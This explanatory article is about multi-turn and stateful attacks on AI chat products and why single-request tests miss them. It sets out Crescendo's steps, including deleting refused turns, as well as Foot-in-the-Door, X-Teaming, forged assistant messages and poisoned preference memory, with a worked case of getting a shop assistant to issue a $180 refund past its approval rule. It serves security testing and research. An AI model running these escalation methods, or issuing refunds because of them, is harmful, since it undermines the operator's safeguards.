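# Multi-turn and stateful attacks on AI products, and why single-request security tests miss them

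## How a chat product keeps state, and what a single-request test observes

A chat product is software that lets people converse with a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and the help window of an online shop are examples. Software engineers use the word "state" for everything such a product carries forward as people use it. State includes the earlier messages of the conversation, sometimes a summary of them, sometimes notes about a customer that last for months, and the effects of anything the product did, such as cancelling an order. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads an attempt over several messages, none of which has to look harmful. Multi-turn attacks are one kind of stateful attack, which is any attack that works only because the product carried something forward, possibly from a different conversation or customer.

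In a common security test, the tester sends one request to a product that holds no state from earlier use, reads the response and marks it pass or fail. These tests take little effort to run and are easy to repeat. They do find faults, but they cannot find one that depends on what happened before the request.

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that can look up orders and call a refund tool, a small program that pays money back to the customer's card. The assistant also stores customer preferences (clothing sizes, language, where to leave a parcel) in memory between visits. The shop requires staff approval for refunds above $100, but this rule exists only as a sentence in the instructions the shop wrote for the model, and the refund tool pays whatever amount the assistant requests.

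### The product rebuilds the conversation for every reply

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chat model starts anew with each user prompt, with no record of earlier messages. The conversation seems continuous because the product puts those messages back into the model's input every time. A service that retains nothing between calls is stateless. OpenAI uses that word for text requests to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request.

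That history is a list of messages, each labeled with a role. Anthropic's guide shows a list in which a "user" message greets Claude, Anthropic's model, an "assistant" message returns the greeting, and a second user message asks for a description of large language models. The model receives all three together and writes the fourth. Because the earlier messages are sent again, the input in the guide's sample outputs grows from 12 tokens for the greeting alone to 30 for the three-message list (a token is a word or a piece of one). To continue the conversation, the developer's program adds the reply to the list as another assistant message, which Anthropic asks developers to keep unchanged.

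Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, write the same thing as a formula:

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, and $r_t$ is the model's reply. A turn is one user message and its reply. The vertical bar means "given", and $H_{t-1}$ is the history before turn $t$, the list of message-reply pairs from $(q_1, r_1)$ to $(q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. After the reply, the product adds $(q_t, r_t)$ to the list to form $H_t$, the history for the next turn. The model can therefore refuse a request after one history and comply with the same request after another. Whatever a user gets the model to write at turn 2 also becomes part of the model's input at turn 3.

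Role labels mark where each message came from and how much its instructions should count. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the company that built the application, user for the end user's input, assistant for the model's output, and tool for the output of programs such as an order lookup. In Anthropic's interface, the application's builder writes the system instructions, so the shop's refund rule would be a system message there and a developer message at OpenAI. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own, so the assistant should ignore a line in an order record that tells it to skip approval. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its production models do not yet fully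 match the document.

The application sets the labels, and the model cannot check them. Both companies let a developer send assistant messages that the model never produced, which has legitimate uses, such as shaping the start of an answer. But an attacker who controls the caller can also label their own text "assistant".

The list also cannot grow indefinitely. OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and any reasoning. OpenAI's example, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, has a window of 128,000 tokens, of which at most 16,384 can be output. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the window, the product trims it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to estimate the length before each call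 and, if it is too great, to keep fewer recent messages or shorten the summary. In a long conversation, $H_{t-1}$ may therefore be an edited version of what took place.

### Where state lives, and who can write to it

A product can carry forward more than the history in the formula. The table lists the usual places where state is kept, and the people and programs that can change each one.

| Place | What it holds in the shop's case | Who can write to it |
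|---|---|---|
| History held by the client | The message list, in the customer's browser or app | Whoever controls the client, role labels included |
| Thread held by the server | The same list, on the shop's or the model provider's computers | The customer adds user messages; the product adds replies and tool results |
| Summary written by compaction | A short text in place of older messages | The model or the server, working from text that the customer partly supplied |
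| Persistent memory | Customer preferences from earlier visits | The product, often because of something a customer said |
| Files and records changed by tools | Orders, refunds, support tickets | The assistant through its tools, staff, and other sessions or programs with access |

The first two rows can look identical to the customer. Wei and colleagues point out that someone who calls a model through an API can specify the whole history, while someone typing into a web page can add only a user message. But if the shop's web page stores the list in the browser and the shop's server forwards whatever it receives, a customer who knows how to edit browser traffic can also specify the whole history. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) traces a working attack to this design.

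Server-held threads vary in how long they last. OpenAI's conversation objects have a durable identifier that a developer can reuse across sessions and devices (a session is one conversation or task from start to end). OpenAI keeps single responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on the contents of a conversation object. Anthropic's message threads, which are in beta, expire five minutes after the last request. The model still has no memory of its own, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input even when the developer sends only the newest message. A test that reuses an old conversation identifier has not started fresh, regardless of what the chat window shows.

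Compaction replaces older parts of a long conversation with something shorter. In OpenAI's version, the server does this once the token count crosses a threshold the developer set, and returns the result in encrypted form. Persistent memory outlasts the session, and the effects of tool calls can last longer still. The Model Spec warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse. Issuing a refund is another example, since closing the chat window or deleting the thread does not recover the money.

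For a whole product, then, the formula needs a wider term than the history:

$$(r_t, S_t) = P(q_t, S_{t-1})$$

$P$ is the product, and $S$ is everything in the table. Each request produces a reply and a new state, which may matter more than the reply. $S$ can also change between a customer's turns, because other sessions and staff write to the same records.

### The single-request test, the judge and the attack success rate

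A single-request test is a test case with one request from a fresh state, one response and one verdict. Research papers on models usually call it "single-turn". A test harness, the software that runs the test cases, puts the product into the fresh state $S_0$, sends $q_1$, stores $r_1$ and records a verdict. In the notation above, it measures $P(q_1, S_0)$ and does nothing further with $S_1$. The fresh state defines the test, rather than the number of network calls, because one call to a stateless API can carry a history of a hundred messages.

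A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a response and the harmful prompt behind it and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The judge may be a person, a keyword search, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks 1, so if 7 of 200 attempts succeed, the ASR is 3.5%.

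That figure depends heavily on *what counts as one attempt*. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against the same model. The first score counted a prompt as a success if the best of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second used a single response per prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries ($1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$). They also sampled 50 responses to each of a set of unaltered harmful prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model, at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

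A test's budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts it allows the attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, against GPT-5 with two different budgets. Its attack success rate was 56.6% with up to 50 interactions per goal, and 31.8% with at most 10 interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The judge mattered even more for another attack, Foot-In-The-Door. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

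Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates average 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second, because the judge's errors raise the first rate and lower the second.

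Some testers repeat each request. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) criticises what it calls single-try ASR (attack success rate), and proposes running each attack on the target several times and averaging the verdicts. This is an improvement because a model's replies vary between runs. But every run starts with no chat history, so repetition measures only the randomness from that one starting point.

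### A test that the shop's assistant passes

In a reasonable single-request test for the shop, the harness creates a customer with one delivered order, a $180 pair of headphones. The customer's only message asks for an immediate full refund and claims that a supervisor has already agreed to it. The assistant replies that a refund of this size needs approval and passes the case to staff. The judge fails the assistant if the refund tool pays out more than $100 without an approval on record. The tool pays nothing, so the assistant passes.

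The harness has recorded the request, the reply, the verdict and, if its author was careful, the tool calls. Without the tool calls, it could pass an assistant that declined a refund in its reply but issued it anyway. The record doesn't show how the assistant would answer the same message at turn 12 or on the customer's next visit. It also doesn't show what the request changed in the product's stored state. If the message had asked the assistant to save a false "preference" about refunds, a polite confirmation would probably have passed too.

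The same $180 could still leave the shop by other routes:

- over several turns, each a small step beyond the last
- after a very long message or conversation full of examples of the assistant granting such requests
- through a history that contains an assistant message, never written by the model, in which the refund is already agreed
- after the product has cut or summarised the conversation and lost the earlier refusal
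- on a later visit, because of a note in the preference memory
- in two payments of $90, perhaps in different sessions or from different accounts
- by way of an order record that an earlier tool call altered

How many of these attacks would work depends partly on the model, but at least as much on where the shop enforces its rule. If the refund tool checked for an approval in a record that the assistant could not edit, the tool would block most of the conversational attacks, even if the customer had fully persuaded the model. The two $90 refunds would still go through unless the tool also added up earlier refunds on the order.

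### The model and the product are different targets

An assessor can test the bare model through an API or the deployed product that customers use. Anthropic sells both direct access to the model and a ready-made agent system that runs on managed infrastructure. With the model alone, the assessor writes the entire history and can try any conversation, including ones that no customer could produce, but has no refund tool, preference memory or order record without building imitations of them. In the shop's chat window, the assessor can usually write only user messages, but those messages reach everything the shop has put around the model, including filters. Microsoft describes such filters as an additional layer of protection against attacks that the model is vulnerable to.

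Test results do not carry over well between a model and a product built on it. A model may refuse a request when the conversation history is empty, but the product's memory may give it a different starting point. Another model may give in easily but be used behind a tool that checks every payment. Changing the settings also changes the system being tested, which Chouldechova and colleagues describe as a model together with its configuration, including the system prompt and degree of randomness.

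When a provider keeps a model's weights private, testing the model through its API may also measure more than the model itself. OpenAI may insert system messages into API requests, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat their absolute success rates as measurements of whole systems, since the figures for proprietary models may reflect the provider's safeguards, such as GPT-5's safety classifiers, as well as the model's own behaviour.

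## How web application testing handles state

Testers of ordinary websites had to deal with state long before chat products existed. Browsers and web servers communicate through HTTP. *Session Management Testing*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes HTTP as a stateless protocol. The website therefore has to link a visitor's requests itself. It usually gives each visitor a session ID, which the browser keeps in a cookie and sends back with every request. The server stores the visitor's basket and half-finished order under that ID.

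Penetration testers, hired to attack a company's systems before criminals do, can work from OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*. Its session tests concern the link between a visitor and the stored state. In OWASP's *Testing for Session Management Schema*, the tester checks that session cookies are unpredictable, because an attacker who can forge another customer's cookie can take over that customer's session. Wesemann (2011), in *OWASP Session Management "Cheat Sheet"*, quotes a related rule that the browser should hold only an identifier, with the data it refers to kept on the server. A chat product that keeps its message list in the browser breaks this rule. Even a perfect session ID only identifies the customer whose order the server is handling, so the guide's workflow tests cover whether that customer has paid.

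### Skipping the payment step

OWASP's *Test Payment Functionality* describes the usual sequence when an online shop uses an outside company to take card payments. The customer fills a basket, enters an address and types a card number into the payment company's site. If the payment succeeds, the payment company sends the browser back to a success page on the shop's site, and the shop processes the order. If the shop treats a visit to this page as proof of payment, a customer can fill the basket, skip the card form and open the success page directly. Opening the page several times may also make the shop process the order more than once.

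A single-request test of the success page would probably find nothing wrong, because the application starts with no order to ship. Guo (2023) writes in *EvoCrawl* that triggering a vulnerability requires running the vulnerable code while the application is in the required state. The single request may run the code, but it can't also put the application in that state.

OWASP's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (WSTG-BUSL-06) covers the state that single-request tests miss. In an online shop, the tester first completes a normal checkout and captures the request behind each step. The tester then fills a new basket and calls the last step without paying, tries the steps in a different order, resends old requests and edits any status value that the browser supplies. Afterwards, the tester checks the order database to see whether any of these attempts worked. The shop passes if its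 server confirms that the payment went through before shipping anything, regardless of the status the browser sends.

The same chapter covers processes that stop halfway or resume later. If a shop credits loyalty points when a purchase starts, the tester cancels the purchase and checks that the points disappear. If a message board compares new posts with a list of banned words, the tester submits a harmless post and then edits the words in, because some boards don't check edits. If payments are started and confirmed in separate steps, OWASP recommends starting two and confirming them one at a time to see whether the daily limit still applies at confirmation. The two $90 refunds from the shop's support assistant need the same kind of test.

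No tool comes with these tests ready-made. OWASP warns that workflow faults are so specific to each application that testers must use its requirements to write "careful manual misuse cases", which describe how an attacker would abuse a feature.

### Attacks planted in one request and triggered by another

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to send a malicious script to a visitor's browser, which runs the script as if the site had written it. In the reflected form, the site returns the script in its response to the request that contained it, for example when a search page repeats the search term. In the stored form, the attacker posts the script as a comment, the site saves it, and it runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page.

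Second-order SQL injection, also called stored SQL injection, uses the same delay to attack a database through SQL, the language applications use to query it. Suppose a customer registers with a "first name" that contains a fragment of SQL. The registration page stores it safely as text. Later, another page searches for users with similar first names and pastes the stored name directly into its SQL query. The database then executes part of the name as a command, which might delete the user table.

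In the notation for a whole product, the two requests are

$$(r_1, S_1) = P(q_1, S_0), \qquad (r_2, S_2) = P(q_2, S_1)$$

The attacker's text is in $q_1$, but $r_1$ can be an ordinary confirmation. The harm occurs when the application handles $q_2$, which can be an innocent request from someone else. A tester who reads only $r_1$ will miss the attack, and so will a filter that inspects only $q_2$.

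### What scanners miss

A web vulnerability scanner automates part of a tester's work by crawling a site (following its links and forms), submitting attack inputs and examining the pages that come back. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested eleven scanners, from free programs to products costing tens of thousands of dollars. They built the target, a photo-selling website called WackoPicko, with 16 known vulnerabilities. Each scanner ran in three configurations: with only the site's address, with a login, and after a person had demonstrated the site by visiting the vulnerable pages, uploading a picture, buying one and using a coupon. The researchers restored the server to the same ten users, nine pictures and five administrators before every run.

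No scanner detected eight of the 16 vulnerabilities in any configuration. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

Several of the eight misses come from state. Five scanners created user accounts, yet none detected the second-order SQL injection in the first-name field, and possibly none tested for it. Another vulnerability could be reached only by uploading a picture, which no scanner did without a demonstration. A third let a customer apply the same coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing, and a scanner can find that only if it can tell that the first use is legitimate and the second is not. Other misses had different causes. For instance, the scanners missed a predictable administrator cookie because nobody had given them an administrator's password.

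The most instructive missed vulnerability was in the comments on pictures. The site first showed a preview with special characters converted, so that the browser would display a script instead of running it. After the user confirmed, the site published the comment without this protection. Doupé and colleagues think most scanners stopped testing after the safe preview, which saved time but missed the vulnerability. One scanner, WebInspect, published a working attack but never reported it.

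Ten of the eleven scanners found the stored script vulnerability in the site's guestbook in at least one configuration, so storage alone did not prevent most of them from detecting it. The guestbook published comments without a preview step. *State of the Art* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) examined eight scanners in the same year and also found that they detected second-order attacks poorly.

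These products are old, and one purpose-built site can't give a general detection rate. But *ReScan*, a later paper by Drakonakis, Ioannidis and Polakis, still describes many scanners as poorly equipped to navigate modern web applications.

### Inferring state from the outside

*Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) describes a scanner that works out a site's states without access to its code. If an identical request gets a different response, the scanner infers that something in between changed the state. For example, the scanner opens the home page, logs in, and opens the home page again. A new link appears, so the scanner infers that the site has a second state and that it needs to test the home page in both.

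To apply this rule, the scanner has to decide what counts as a different response. It ignores most of the text and compares the links and forms, since these determine what a user can do next. It also sends requests one at a time, as a person would, because parallel requests would hide which of them caused the change. To choose the likely cause among the requests since the last identical one, it scores each request $i$:

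$$\mathrm{score}_i = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{t_i + 1}{n_i + 1}\right)^2 + \frac{b_i}{d_i + 1}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the scanner has made the request, $t_i$ is how many of those times it attributed a state change to the request, and $d_i$ is the number of requests made since. The bonus $b_i$ is 0.2 for a POST request, which submits data, and 0.1 for a GET request, which normally only fetches a page. Suppose the scanner adds an item to a basket for the first time, views a product page and then finds the home page changed. The basket request scores $0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85$. If the scanner has viewed the product page nine times without a change, that request scores only $0.19 + 0.1 = 0.29$, even though it is more recent, so the scanner attributes the change to the basket request.

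The scanner then merges states that appear to be the same, so that logging in and out ten times doesn't produce twenty states. It keeps two states separate if the same request leads to a different kind of page in each, or if they have no pages in common. The result is a state machine, a map of states and the requests that lead from one to another.

With this map, the scanner can fuzz the site by sending many altered inputs to find faults. If an input changes the state, the scanner looks for requests that restore the previous state, such as removing an item from the basket. No request can undo a purchase, so the scanner resets the site to its initial state and repeats the earlier requests.

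Doupé and colleagues compared the 2012 scanner with three other tools on eight web applications, measuring how much of each application's code each tool caused to run. Their scanner had the highest coverage on all eight. The fairest comparison is with w3af, an open-source scanner, because the two shared an attack component and differed mainly in how they crawled. On WackoPicko, the state-aware scanner covered 242% more code than a simple page downloader, and w3af covered 101% more. On the photo gallery application, the gains were almost equal, at 16.2% and 15.8%.

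The gain in vulnerabilities found was smaller. Across the eight applications, the state-aware scanner reported nine real vulnerabilities, including three that no other tool found, while w3af reported six. Greater coverage gives a scanner more chances to find a vulnerability, but its attack inputs still have to trigger it.

Doupé and colleagues also rule out using the scanner on a site with other active users, because another user's comment can change a page and make the application appear to be in a new state. They removed the "recently online" list from two discussion forums before testing them because it changed with time.

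### Chained requests, macros and session rules

Many web applications also offer an API, which has no pages or links to crawl. RESTler, a fuzzer Microsoft researchers introduced in 2019, reads the API's machine-readable description to determine what each request needs and returns. If "create order" returns an order number and "pay for order" requires one, RESTler infers that creation comes first and copies the number from the response into the next request. It starts with single requests, keeps those the server accepts, and gradually extends them into longer sequences. It looks mainly for server errors, and extra checks can catch faults such as a deleted record that remains accessible. It will not flag an order that ships without payment unless someone writes a check for that rule.

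A proxy tool such as Burp Suite sits between the tester's browser and the site and records the requests, but the tester decides which sequence to test. The tester can save a series of requests as a macro, for example logging in, filling a basket and entering an address. A session rule sets when the tool replays the macro and which fresh values, such as a new cookie or a one-time form token, it copies into the request under test. To test the checkout, the tester can have the tool replay every step before the payment and then request the success page.

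In the 2010 study, having a person demonstrate how to upload a picture helped some of the scanners. After the demonstration, AppScan uploaded 324 pictures and WebInspect uploaded 166. Three other products still failed because their own recording tools could not handle a file upload.

### Five assumptions of request-based tools

A harness that sends separate requests to an AI product and judges each response usually relies on five assumptions, all of which already fail on some websites.

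1. Each case starts fresh. The harness assumes that earlier cases left nothing behind. Some scanners in the 2010 study sent file names to WackoPicko as attack inputs, and the guestbook published them. The scanners later found these names on the page and wrongly reported that the server was leaking its file locations.
2. The verdict can be read from the immediate response. In second-order SQL injection, the response to the planted input is a normal registration page.
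3. A refused input is finished with. The harness drops an input once the product has rejected it or made it safe, as most scanners apparently did when they saw the comment preview.
4. The same input gives the same result. When a page in one of the 2012 tests kept changing, the scanner skipfish labelled it random and skipped its checks. Skipfish's own requests were changing the page, which contained a real vulnerability.
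5. Cases can run in any order. On the same application, w3af logged itself out before it reached the vulnerable comment form, so it missed the fault too.

### How far the comparison holds

Web testing methods work almost unchanged on the records behind the shop's assistant. An order is unpaid, paid, shipped or refunded, and the shop's rules determine which changes between these states are allowed. A tester can list the forbidden changes, try to make each one through the assistant, and check the order record to see whether it worked. Misuse cases still apply, as does the requirement that the server, rather than the client, enforce the sequence of steps. A fuzzer like RESTler can also test the refund tool directly, without the model, to see which payments the tool would block.

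A conversation has no comparable list of states. With only 20 possible user messages at each of ten turns, there are $20^{10}$ sequences, about ten trillion, before counting the model's different replies. A shop's database can also hold any number of different baskets, but the 2012 scanner could ignore most of those differences because programmers write code that branches on a few conditions, such as whether the basket is empty. A tester can group conversations similarly, for example by whether the assistant has already refused or whether the customer has claimed a supervisor's approval. But no code guarantees that the model will treat every conversation in a group alike, and a change of wording may change the reply.

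The rule that a different response means a different state does not hold for an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants a refund request 5% of the time from a fresh state. Two identical requests from that state will get different verdicts 9.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$), even though the state is the same. Suppose a few turns of persuasion then raise the rate to 30%. One request before the persuasion and one after it will still get the same verdict 68% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30$), so the rule usually misses a sixfold increase. To detect the increase reliably, the tester has to repeat the request many times from each starting point and compare the rates.

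Macros partly carry over to testing AI assistants. A tool can replay a customer's recorded messages, but the assistant may answer the second message differently this time, so the third may no longer make sense.

The test for stored attacks also works well for AI products. The tester plants text in one request, sends an innocent request later, perhaps from another account, and looks for the effect. The usual fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which passes the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable fix, because they receive instructions and data in one stream of text, and role labels don't separate the two reliably. A hostile note in the shop's preference memory can therefore influence the assistant even if the database that stores it is immune to SQL injection.

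## Gradual escalation within a conversation

The conversation history is the easiest state for an attacker to change, because every message a customer sends becomes part of it. In a gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a request the assistant should grant and moves in small steps towards one it should refuse. The best-known method is Crescendo. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents it as a jailbreak, a way to make a model produce something its safety training should lead it to refuse. Crescendo requires only ordinary access to the chat.

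### Crescendo step by step

A person can carry out Crescendo by hand. Russinovich and colleagues also wrote a program, Crescendomation, in which a second language model plays the attacker. It works like this:

1. Open harmlessly. The program starts an empty conversation, and the attacking model asks the target a general question about the topic.
2. Build on the reply. The attacking model reads the latest reply and a summary of the earlier ones, then writes a question that takes the target's own words a little further.
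3. Check each reply. One judge looks for a refusal or a filter message. Another estimates from 0 to 100 how fully the reply achieves the goal. An extra judge reviews that verdict, because GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a reply achieved the goal but would not mark it as a success.
4. Back up after a refusal. The program deletes the refused question from the conversation, so the target's next answer starts from a history without a refusal. The attacking model keeps a note of what failed. The program can back up ten times.
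5. Stop at success or after ten rounds. Russinovich and colleagues describe success as the end point, although their printed algorithm contains only the cap on rounds. The program makes ten independent runs for each goal.

In the shop, the attacker is a customer who wants the $180 refund without staff approval. The customer might first ask how refunds work, and then what staff consider before approving a large one. Suppose the assistant lists several reasons, including a fault that appears after delivery. The customer says this one applies and asks what happens next, and the assistant describes a full refund. The final message only asks the assistant to go ahead. It contains no amount and no claim about a supervisor, so it looks far less suspicious than the message in the single-request test. The judge then checks whether the refund tool issued the refund.

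Whether the attacker can back up depends on the product. In their manual attacks, Russinovich and colleagues edited the refused message in ChatGPT and Gemini. When an interface had no edit function, they started a new chat. If the shop's chat window doesn't allow editing, the customer has to continue with the refusal in the history or start over. With backing up switched off, one political misinformation task still succeeded in every run against GPT-4, but an extremist manifesto became hard to obtain. Doubling the rounds to 20 made up for only part of the loss.

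### The original results

Russinovich and colleagues attacked seven models by hand on ten tasks, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those 69, a filter caught Gemini's finished output.

The researchers then ran the automated version of Crescendo on 50 harmful requests, ten times each. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and 49 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once. Against Gemini Pro, 82.6% of runs succeeded, and all 50 requests succeeded at least once. Most tasks took fewer than five turns on average. On GPT-4, Crescendo beat four other attacks by 16 to 34 percentage points. The abstract reports this lead as 29–61% because it divides each gap by Crescendo's own success rate.

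GPT-4 was also the attacker and the judge in these tests, though the researchers checked the highest-scoring replies themselves. The target models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

### What the related attacks change

The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) groups 45 multi-turn jailbreaks by what the attacker organises from turn to turn. In dialogue escalation, attackers organise the content of the messages. In strategy refinement, they organise a plan, which some revise as the replies come in. In trajectory branching, they explore and compare several versions of a conversation, and in session splitting, they spread parts of the goal over separate sessions. One method can belong to several groups.

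| Attack | What it changes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Each request builds on the target's last reply | Escalation and refinement |
| Foot-in-the-Door | The attacker obtains small agreements and raises the sensitivity step by step | Escalation |
| ActorBreaker | Questions approach the goal through related people and topics | Escalation and refinement |
| X-Teaming | Several attacker models share the planning, writing, checking and rewriting | Escalation and refinement |
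| Tempest, a tree search | The attacker tries several continuations and carries partial successes forward | Refinement and branching |

Li and colleagues list ActorBreaker under its earlier name, ActorAttack. When they tested its components, adding more related people and topics made the attack more effective, with diminishing returns. Removing the chain of reasoning that leads from each person or topic to the goal weakened the attack more than using fewer of them did.

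They also ran X-Teaming in three configurations, each limited to seven turns. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 54% of goals with one fixed plan, on 64% when a simple algorithm chose among several plans by their scores, and on 82% when a language model read the whole conversation and chose. The configurations ranked in the same order on the three other models. The configurations differed in several parts, so the gain can't be credited to the planner alone.

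An attacker could use tree search against the shop's assistant once it has listed its reasons for approving large refunds. The attacker would try five different follow-ups from that point and continue with the most promising one. This requires an edit function, control of the conversation history, or several parallel conversations. If the attacker uses parallel conversations, the shop would have to link them to notice the search.

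### Why escalation works

A longer attack might succeed simply because it gives the attacker more tries. Li and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests. They compared making each request directly once, rewording it up to ten times after refusals, and using Foot-in-the-Door for up to ten turns.

| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
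| Reworded after each refusal | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Rewording raised success rates by at most six points, while escalation raised them by at least 39. These differences are more trustworthy than the rates because GPT-4o was the only judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that Foot-in-the-Door's rate depends heavily on the judge.

Another experiment kept the number of messages constant and changed their order. Questions of rising severity succeeded more often than either repeated mild questions or a random order on four of seven models, most clearly on Llama 3 (82% against 46% and 48%). On the other three, the rising order tied with one of the alternatives, so the evidence for careful ordering is weaker than the evidence against repetition alone. The best pace also varied by model. Holding back and then making a large final jump in severity raised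 the success rate on Llama 3 from 68% to 96%, but cut it on Qwen2 from 100% to 28%.

A common explanation is that no single message shows the intent. Russinovich and colleagues examined this with a three-message attack that got Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first two messages asked for background, and the last asked for the paragraph but referred to the word only as "it". The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal. The estimate was 99.9% with the full conversation. It fell below 1% when the last message identified the word indirectly but unmistakably, with the earlier messages unchanged.

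But hidden intent can't explain every case. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent seven models openly harmful requests, each once alone and once as the last message of a five-message script. GPT-4o Mini complied with 0.7% of the requests about illegal activities when they were sent alone and 33.5% when they followed the earlier messages. GPT-5's compliance rose from 28.9% to 43.9%. The requests were worded identically in both cases, so the earlier messages must have changed how the models treated a request whose purpose was already visible.

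In some cases, history lowered the rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% on the same requests. On offensive content, GPT-4o's fell from 73.8% to 66.0% and GPT-5 Mini's from 78.8% to 68.2%. A tester who adds earlier turns to a request should therefore also keep the version without them.

As a further explanation, Russinovich and colleagues suggest that models follow patterns in recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. In the swear-word example, leaving out the opening message cut the estimate for the last message from 99.9% to 17.3%. The researchers also fed in the model's previous reply one sentence at a time, and the estimate mostly rose with each sentence. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible.

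These tests cover one short attack on one old model. They also don't show how much of the effect came from what the text said and how much from the model having written it. In a related test, sentences the researchers wrote also made Llama 2 more likely to swear. Related text therefore seems to have some influence no matter who wrote it, though the model's own words may have more.

The remaining explanation is that safety training concentrates on single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo against a model trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In an earlier study, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. In the 2025 tests, automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of runs.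 Part of the gap may come from Crescendo's larger budget, since each run could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. The model that scored the runs also did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes safety training that includes the intermediate steps of successful attacks as well as the final harmful request. Including those steps made multi-turn attacks succeed less often, as the explanation predicts. Single-turn attacks also succeeded less often, so some of the benefit may come from better training data in general.

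### How much of the conversation the attack needs

An attack that took five turns to find may not need all five to work again. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by deleting the earliest attacker messages from a conversation and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new one. The target answered each remaining message afresh. They call the smallest number of final messages that still works the effective horizon:

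$$H_{\mathrm{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \geq v - \epsilon\}$$

Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed drop in score. If a five-turn attack still works with only its last two messages, its effective horizon is 2, or 40% of the original length.

Wei and colleagues measured two automated attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, each limited to five turns. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50% to 60% of the original length. In a larger X-Teaming run with 111 successful five-turn attacks, it averaged 51%, or between two and three messages.

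Two-turn attacks are easier to interpret because they need either one message or both. On average, they needed 73% of their original length for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of the X-Teaming cases and 64% of the TROJail cases. A single-request test containing the right last message could have caught those cases, but would have missed the other 46% and 36%.

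The method probably makes horizons look somewhat shorter than they are. A model's replies vary, so each replay gives the attack another chance to succeed, and the method uses the shortest successful replay. If a message works 30% of the time with no history, about 30% of the attacks ending in that message will seem to need no history. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that running each replay several times would give more robust estimates.

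Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that a harmful request needs a long build-up in the conversation history to succeed. The early turns may still have been necessary to find the later messages, because the attacker wrote those after reading the target's replies. Wei and colleagues did not test Crescendo, whose requests often refer to something the target has just written. In the swear-word example, removing one of the three messages eliminated most of the effect.

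Extra history can even hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, 13.8% of attacks had succeeded in the first five turns. Continuing the failed conversations raised the total to 22.0%. Going back to each conversation's best point and keeping only the messages needed to reach it raised the total to 33.9%, though finding those messages takes extra requests.

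### Why a filter that reads one message fails

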